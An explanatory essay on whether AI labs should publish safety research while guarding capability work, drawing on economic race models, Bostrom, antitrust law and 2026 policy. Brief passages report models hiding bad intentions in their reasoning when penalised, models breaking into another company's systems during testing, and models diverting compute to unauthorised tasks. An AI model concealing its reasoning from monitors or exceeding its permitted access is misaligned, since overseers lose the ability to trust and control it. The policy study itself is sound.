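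A lab can benefit from sharing safety knowledge with a rival, because the rival's accident may drive away the lab's own customers too. Suppose labs A and B have 100 customers each, and lab B has a serious accident. If 30 of lab B's customers move to lab A, lab A gains from the accident. But if only 10 move, and 25 of lab A's own customers stop using AI, lab A loses 15 customers overall and would have been better off giving lab B a method that prevented the accident. The American nuclear industry adopted shared inspections after Three Mile Island for the same reason. Lab A still gets only part of the benefit of its safety research, so it will do less of it than would be best for everyone, as with other public goods.

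The argument is weaker for safety features that customers can see. A company can easily demonstrate that its model answers a reasonable request that a competitor's model refuses, and to a customer, better-judged refusals look like better capability. Business customers also pay for reliability, such as a model that does not take unauthorised actions. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to keep the methods behind these features secret.

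Catastrophic risk is different because it reaches customers whichever vendor they use, so they gain almost nothing by choosing a vendor that is slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe. A lab therefore has little commercial reason to do research on preventing catastrophes or to keep that research secret. However, the two kinds of safety work often overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a nuisance to a business and a possible sign of a more dangerous loss of control, so a lab might keep secret a method that addresses both problems.

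Better public testing could lead labs to share less safety knowledge. One lab's failure damages the whole industry's reputation only when customers can't tell which labs are safer. As independent comparisons improve, labs can more easily advertise their safety, which gives them more reason to invest in it but also to keep their results private.

### What labs publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and requiring researchers to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models in capability or safety. The embargo fits the prediction that labs guard capability work, but the reluctance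 to publish unflattering safety results does not, because others could use those results.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team could mostly publish freely before OpenAI disbanded it, and that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. Informal spread probably helps nearby companies more than labs in China.

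At Anthropic, a senior member of the technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. In 2025 another researcher there said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts come from a handful of mostly unnamed people and cover different years, so they can't be used to determine which company is the most open. In all of them, though, some safety research stays inside the company.

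Much safety knowledge may stay inside the company that produced it for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes time away from research, and many results are too small to be worth writing up. Some critics also suspect "safety hoarding", in which a company withholds important safety findings to avoid bad publicity or regulation, or to gain a selling point. Outsiders can't tell hoarding from lack of time, because in both cases no paper appears.

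Outsiders also cannot work out σ by counting papers, because they do not know how much research a lab has done. Suppose a lab completes 25 safety projects in one year and publishes 20, then completes 200 the next year and publishes 40. Its published output has doubled, but the share that rivals can use has fallen from 80 to 20 percent. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the number of projects completed with the number published, and see how long important findings waited before publication. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data on research speed suggests such an audit is possible, though Anthropic's redactions suggest the public might not see all of it.

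Labs publish some safety findings that rivals can use. In 2025 OpenAI warned that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them and still misbehave. Researchers from several organisations later issued a joint warning.

This finding matters to any lab that monitors its models by reading their reasoning, and it would do little to make a rival's model more powerful. Both models of scientific sharing suggest that labs would publish this kind of result.

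Labs have also disclosed accidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A break-in has an outside victim, so a lab may have less choice about revealing it than about revealing an internal result. News of an accident also helps rivals less than an explanation of how to prevent another one.

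### Safety data at driverless-car companies

The evidence of hoarding is better for makers of driverless cars. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes at twelve companies developing fully autonomous vehicles. The interviews, held by video in 2023, lasted 50 to 90 minutes and covered how the companies handled this data and what stopped them from sharing it.

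Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private knowledge that gave their company a competitive edge. They also said the data was expensive to prepare and could reveal details of the company's models and infrastructure. Even sharing it within a company could be politically difficult. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to sharing is a lack of incentive, more than a lack of tools. Companies rarely share more than regulators require, and the required reports often leave out the details that would explain a crash.

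The researchers found interviewees through their own professional networks and spoke to one person per company, so the study shows how some insiders think but not how common their views are. Driverless car companies also have more reason than chatbot companies to hoard safety knowledge. They can't sell rides until they convince regulators and passengers that their cars are safe, so safety is a large part of their product. An AI company can sell a model without showing that it could never cause a catastrophe. The study is therefore a better guide to how companies share knowledge about safety features that customers pay for than to how they share research on catastrophic risk.

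Car companies have sometimes shared safety advances, as when Volvo gave up its patent on the modern seat belt and let other manufacturers copy it. But unlike a seat belt, which is a finished device, crash records reveal how a company builds its systems. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without exposing the models that handle them. AI labs could similarly share the situations in which their models misbehaved and keep their training methods private.

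### Private exchange and antitrust law

Labs can also share findings privately, which suits material such as a working jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025. The Forum's members that year were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the sharing is voluntary and that very few details of how it works are public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the members exchange. The agreement makes safety knowledge a club good, which may raise σ among the six members without helping anyone else.

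In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. They may equally have wanted to protect commercial secrets.

The main American law at issue is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead expects most joint testing and sharing of incident reports to pass that test, as long as labs do not also exchange commercial information such as prices or release dates. But both the government and private companies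 can sue, and a lab may decide that the legal risk outweighs the benefit.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a lab can publish alone, so antitrust law does not explain why a lab leaves a safety paper unpublished. The law matters more when labs exchange information privately or work together, and most when they pause development. If labs agree to stop developing a dangerous kind of model, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restriction on output. The risk is small if each lab decides independently to pause, and there is none if a law requires all of them to.

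Felstead surveyed four possible fixes in 2025:

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which puts joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act excludes restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses.
- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute drafted a version for AI in May 2025.
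- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for AI safety research. This would be quicker than a new law but would not stop private lawsuits.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

In June 2026 Representative Latta of Ohio proposed an exemption much like the one for cyber threats. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would protect exchanges of information about serious AI security risks, as well as joint delays if the labs first gave written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. A lab that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. These controls could make dual-use findings easier to share, since a rival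 would be less free to use them in its capability research.

Some senators also supported a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to add an exemption to a defence bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a proposed bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security risks.

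AI companies also asked for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

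The critics have more reason to suspect a joint slowdown than shared safety research. Companies that agree to delay new products could use safety as a pretext for limiting competition, but exchanging a test for deceptive behaviour gives them much less opportunity to do so. A law could protect the exchange without also permitting the slowdown.

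## Should safety work be published and capabilities guarded?

One response is for labs to publish their safety work, which raises the safety spillover rate σ, and guard their capability work, which lowers the capability spillover rate κ.

The idea of publishing safety work while guarding capabilities goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom treats openness as several separate choices, because a lab can be open about one thing and closed about another.

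| What a lab could be open about | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if it reveals little else | Outside researchers can contribute work and a fresh view |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | It favours projects with widely attractive goals and builds trust |
| Current capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
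| Science, algorithms and source code | Good in the near term, risky later | It brings competitors closer together |

Bostrom worries that open science and code would make the last stage of a race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers are close to the front. A leader that finished a powerful system but needed six more months to build and test a way of controlling it could then lose its lead by waiting. It could also lose its lead by using a safe version that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. General openness also speeds up safety work less than capability work, because safety work would be fairly open anyway.

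Bostrom adds that early openness does little harm, because algorithms that a lab publishes long before the last stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A lab could start open and close later. But a lab that keeps that option cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a promise is one of the main attractions of openness.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this policy for states, on the view that governments will soon take over the AI race. States would publish the code, training procedures and evaluations behind their alignment methods in enough detail for others to reproduce them. For example, if the United States found a better way to detect deceptive outputs and classified it, the country would gain a temporary safety edge, but its adversaries' systems would remain just as dangerous. Publishing the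 method would let it keep its capability lead while reducing the chance that anyone loses control of an AI system. The post argues that this reduction in risk far outweighs the small loss of lead time.

According to the post, open alignment work should also make AI-enabled dictatorship less likely. This is harder to accept, because a method that makes a model reliably obey its operator is as useful to a dictator as to anyone else. Publication would help mainly by letting citizens see how a government controls its AI systems.

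### The five premises

The policy makes a disaster less likely if five things are true:

1. Labs can separate safety knowledge from capability knowledge.
2. Rivals adopt the safety methods that others publish.
3. Rivals do not spend the gain on racing.
4. Secrecy about capabilities holds, and the leader uses the time it buys for safety.
5. Labs keep producing safety work that their rivals get free.

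Learning from human feedback is the usual counterexample to publishing safety work while guarding capabilities, since it made models both better behaved and far more useful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that research falls along a spectrum, and that interpretability tools, evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and the results of adversarial testing add little capability. For mixed methods, states would remove the details that help capabilities and, where that is impossible, accept a small loss. This conflicts with the post's requirement that third parties be able to reproduce a method before deployment, because that may be impossible without the key details.

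Some research can be split into safety and capability parts. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) suggests publishing the code that defines a system's goal but not the code that optimises the system for it, so that outsiders could check the goal without learning how to build the system. But the dual-use share, λ, varies so much between projects that labs would have to decide case by case whether it is low enough for publication to be worthwhile. The 2025 post proposes an independent authority, similar to the American standards agency NIST, to judge what counts as alignment work. This would also make it harder for labs to hide safety findings by calling them capability research.

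The least careful developers are the ones whose adoption of published safety methods matters most, but they are also the least willing to accept safeguards that use computing power and slow down releases. Less demanding methods do spread, however, as adversarial training has among nearly all leading developers. Publication also matters because a rival cannot adopt a method it has never seen.

Gan uses the model of a leading country and a follower to estimate how much adoption could help. The follower's own safety research goes half as fast as the leader's. In this version, both countries continue until they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the follower remains dangerous after the leader has finished. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in either country.

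| What the leader does | Follower uses only its own safety research | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% |
| Pauses for as long as it can keep its lead | 94% | 47% |
| Develops slowly, with a quarter of its computing power on safety | 90% | 35% |

Adopting the leader's safety knowledge achieves little in a full-speed race, where the leader by itself runs a 75 percent risk and has had little time to develop that knowledge. It achieves much more if the leader slows down. The figures are optimistic in one respect, because they assume that the follower adopts the knowledge automatically and does no less safety research of its own.

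Rivals that adopt a safety method may use the added safety to go faster. This cancelled the whole benefit in the two-firm model of performance and risk, but at most about a third of it among Gan's three competing labs.

Publishing safety work can still help if rivals use part of the safety gain to race harder. It fails only if they use all of it, as they do in some theoretical models, and nobody has measured how much of the gain a real lab uses this way. Labs can also choose what to publish with this in mind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, advances that let firms build more capable systems safely supported restraint, while advances that only made unsafe systems less dangerous undermined it.

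The case for secrecy depends on how much time it gives the leader and how the leader uses that time. In Gan's model, if the follower learned the leader's methods half as fast, and the danger from both countries ended when one of them finished, the leader could pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. Using all that time would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent. If the leader still paused for only 12 months, the chance would fall to 25 percent. About 60 percent of the benefit therefore depends on the leader choosing to wait longer.

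A leader may not make that choice, and secrecy also makes racing more rewarding. In the worked model, where the labs were identical, this added incentive to race determined the result, and secrecy raised the chance of disaster under every assumption tested. Defenders of secrecy can answer that real labs are unequal, and that secrecy was safer when one lab had three times the other's resources and the race was very decisive. Whether or not labs are equal, distillation, departing staff and theft limit how far they can rely on secrecy.

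Finally, labs may do less safety research if their rivals get it free. In the main version of the worked model, each lab cut its safety effort by a third. Bostrom gives reasons why the total amount of safety research might not fall. Publication lets outsiders contribute, and they have less to gain from capability research than a lab does. They may also be especially useful for safety, because a lab can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. The lab soon learns whether the system works, but gets much less objective feedback about safety.

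Bostrom adds that an unusually careful lab might lose focus by letting in less careful outsiders, although most labs probably think they are unusually careful. Some safety research also requires access to unreleased models, so if a lab stopped doing it because of free riding, outsiders could not take it over.

### How much lead time a published method is worth

A simple calculation can test the comparison between one second of lead time and ten minutes on the doomsday clock. Suppose the leader and its rival each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The leader has a method that would cut the rival's risk to 10 percent if the rival applied it and did not speed up. Publishing it would also give the rival some capability knowledge, which would leave the leader less time for safety research. In Gan's calibration, each month of that research reduces later danger by about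 8 percent.

The table shows how much lead time the leader could lose before publication made a disaster more likely overall.

| Chance that the rival applies the method | Share of the gain the rival spends on racing | Lead time the leader can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 4.9 months |
| 100% | A third | 3.6 months |
| 50% | A third | 2.0 months |
| 20% | A third | 0.8 months |
| Any | All | None |

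Publishing a test for deceptive behaviour would be unlikely to cut a leader's advantage by two months, but a reliable way to grade research plans might, since a rival could use it to train more capable models. Publishing therefore looks sound for much safety research even if only half of rivals respond, but not for methods with a large dual-use share.

The calculation assumes that the leader would have spent all the lost time on safety. If it would have spent that time on capability, losing lead time does no harm by this measure, and publication helps whenever the rival might apply the method and keep part of the gain. The calculation also ignores who wins the race, though a government would probably care about that.

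### Publishing everything or nothing

The main alternatives rely on different premises.

| Policy | Labs can separate the two kinds of knowledge | Rivals adopt safety methods | Rivals do not spend the gain on racing | Secrecy buys time for safety | Labs produce safety work that others get free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety work, guard capabilities | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
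| Publish everything | Not needed | Needed | Needed less, because racing pays less | Not needed | Needed |
| Guard everything | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Share safety work among vetted labs | Needed less, because rules can limit how members use it | Needed from members | Needed | Needed | Needed less, because members can exclude free riders |
| Trade knowledge for restraint | Needed less, because the leader chooses what to share | Not needed | Needed, because the laggard must keep its promise | Needed for what the leader withholds | Not needed |

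Labs that publish everything don't have to sort safety research from capability research. If all labs published their capability findings immediately, Gan's domestic labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Bostrom sees another advantage, since a developer that expects to share in the benefits of AI even if it loses the race has less reason to put speed before safety. In the worked model, this corresponds to raising b, the value of a safe loss.

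But a leader that publishes everything helps foreign rivals and gives up the option of pausing. Bostrom notes that developers who share code may build similar systems with the same flaw, so that they fail together. A widely adopted safety method could also have a hidden flaw, which is a reason for labs to keep working on alternatives. Openness is also harder to reverse than secrecy.

Full publication would reveal each lab's progress as well as its methods, and this does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms with a moderate ability to observe each other may stop early, each without waiting for the other. If they could detect a stop slightly faster, each would prefer to wait for confirmation that its rival had stopped, so neither would stop early. Much faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

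Guarding everything requires the fewest assumptions, but it does nothing to make a rival's systems safer. It makes sense if rivals would ignore published methods or if most safety work were strongly dual-use. But it cuts a lab off from outside criticism, which Bostrom considers especially valuable for safety. Keeping safety work secret also makes the Saviour's Trap more likely, in which each side races because it thinks it is the safer one.

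### Sharing among vetted labs

A small group of labs can exchange material that would be dangerous to publish and set conditions on its use. Krakovna proposed in 2016 that leading companies write joint guidelines on what to share in the short and long term. Such guidelines would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot easily tell how much technical information a company is withholding. Still, Krakovna saw little harm in writing them.

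Members of a group that shares safety work can require each other to contribute, which reduces free riding. The main weakness is that the least careful developers may be outside the group, and a disaster at one of them would harm the members too. A group could deal with this by publishing whatever is safe to publish and restricting only the rest.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that labs share research, data and computing power through a paid broker instead of dealing directly with each other. Each lab would pay a fee that covers the added risk of catastrophe from faster progress. Economists call a charge for harm to others a Pigouvian tax. Labs that bypassed the broker would risk exclusion from later deals. In the model, labs prefer the broker if direct deals are difficult to negotiate and verify, and if sharing is worth much more than the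 fee.

Setting the fee requires estimating how much risk faster progress adds, and estimates of the total risk already differ widely. If the fee were too low, the broker would speed up the race. The mechanism would also have to start before AI progress became too rapid.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in a dangerous technology race, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology.

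A leader may not be able to keep a laggard out of the race by paying it money. While the laggard stays out, the leader's lead grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep that promise. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

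When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example shows why:

- Winning the race is worth 100, and the laggard would win with probability q.
- Racing does harm worth 15 to each side.
- The laggard gains 25 from ordinary advances along the way, so it keeps racing even when it is far behind.
- Under the bargain, the leader wins for certain but gives up 20 by sharing, and the laggard receives knowledge worth 30.

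If q is the laggard's chance of winning the race, the laggard expects a payoff of 100q + 10 from racing and 30 from the bargain, so it accepts the bargain if q is below 20 percent. The leader expects 85 − 100q from racing and 80 from the bargain, so it offers the bargain if q is above 5 percent. A laggard with a 30 percent chance would therefore rather race, and the leader would not offer the bargain to one with a 2 percent chance.

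Stafford and Trager do not model investment in safety, so their result does not show whether the leader should offer safety knowledge or capability knowledge. Safety methods would give the leader little to bargain with, because a leader that fears an accident wants its rival to have them anyway and cannot convincingly threaten to withhold them. Other technical knowledge would give it more to bargain with but may raise κ. The bargain therefore conflicts with guarding capabilities, unless the leader can find discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but of little use in the race.

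Gan shows another way to include safety knowledge in a deal. Gan considers two countries that agree to a 36-month pause while their computing power keeps growing. Either could break out faster as time passes, so deterring a breakout takes more and more monitoring. In the main example, the monitoring becomes too expensive for the countries to continue voluntarily after month 18.9. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the limit moves to month 25.5 because the pause is safer and both countries have more reason to keep it. The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, but the example shows how a safety commitment could make an agreement last longer instead of being offered in exchange for it.

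Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a present-day version of the trade, in which the United States offers other countries assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. Many countries do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner, which makes its assurances less valuable. The provider can also cut off access to a model, unlike knowledge of how to build one. A country that gave up its own programme for access would lose the threat that, in Stafford and Trager's account, makes the leader keep its side of the deal.

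### The nuclear precedent

The permissive action links that the United States shared with the Soviet Union are a precedent for giving safety knowledge to a rival. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that rivals can share a simple safety device as a general idea, but that a complex one requires their engineers to work closely together, which takes trust and may expose secrets. Many AI safety methods are closer to the complex kind, since a developer has to rebuild them for its own models. Publication can still transfer much of what matters, because a paper reaches a rival without any cooperation, but sharing the know-how it leaves out would require the kind of contact that rivals find hardest to arrange.

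The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to Stafford and Trager's bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that scholars still disagree about whether this arrangement has done more good than harm. Critics argue that civilian help led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built, which is the nuclear form of the dual-use problem. Nuclear inspectors can at least look for physical material such as enriched uranium, whereas an AI method leaves no such trace when a lab uses it for something else.

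### What the policy needs alongside it

Governments would have to fund safety research, make careless labs use it and protect the capability work that labs withhold, because publication does none of these things.

Subsidies could offset free riding. A government could give labs money or computing time for safety research on condition that they publish the results. Without conditions, a lab could spend the support on developing AI faster. Dual-use projects would need a different condition, such as sharing the results only with a government institute or vetted labs.

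A regulator could require every developer of advanced models to apply a safeguard once it was cheap and well tested. This would reach developers that ignore published methods and remove the disadvantage that careful labs now accept. It would not stop labs from using the added safety to race faster. In Gan's model, a rule that also set a common pace achieved far more than a higher safety budget alone.

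*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes requiring independent checks before deployment and disclosure of alignment failures. It concedes that state agencies would not agree to this voluntarily and relies on democratic institutions to compel them. Because some governments cannot be compelled by any legislature or court, the post also proposes international inspections modeled on nuclear inspections. It argues that adversaries would accept them because each prefers that nobody have unsafe systems.

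Security measures would help keep κ low, but they can also lower σ. Staff who face penalties for leaking capability work may hold back safety findings that resemble it, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show how easily safety and capability information mix. Governments could reduce this problem by letting labs submit findings they are unsure about publishing to a reviewer who must decide quickly and allow publication by default.

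### What governments did in 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, deals with safety practice inside each company. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm
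- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. These meetings are the only part of the accord that would spread knowledge between rivals, and they resemble sharing among vetted labs more than publication. They cover safety but not capability research. The accord does not require companies to reveal particular methods or guard their capability work, and, as Gan points out, it does not require them to publish their audit results.

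President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only "a start".

Other American measures in 2026 moved away from openness about safety. The June executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the test questions, and a test of hacking skill may itself teach something dangerous. But rivals cannot use a classified test to check their own systems. The voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that supports the order was also not public, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH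 AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

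These reported exemptions depend on whether knowledge is public, not on whether it concerns safety or capability. A published method for detecting deception would be exempt, but so would a published training method that made a rival's models more powerful. The draft could therefore leave Chinese open models, an important channel for capability knowledge, largely unaffected. Unpublished safety work has no reported exemption, so a Chinese lab might need a licence to share it privately with a foreign lab if it involved a listed technology.
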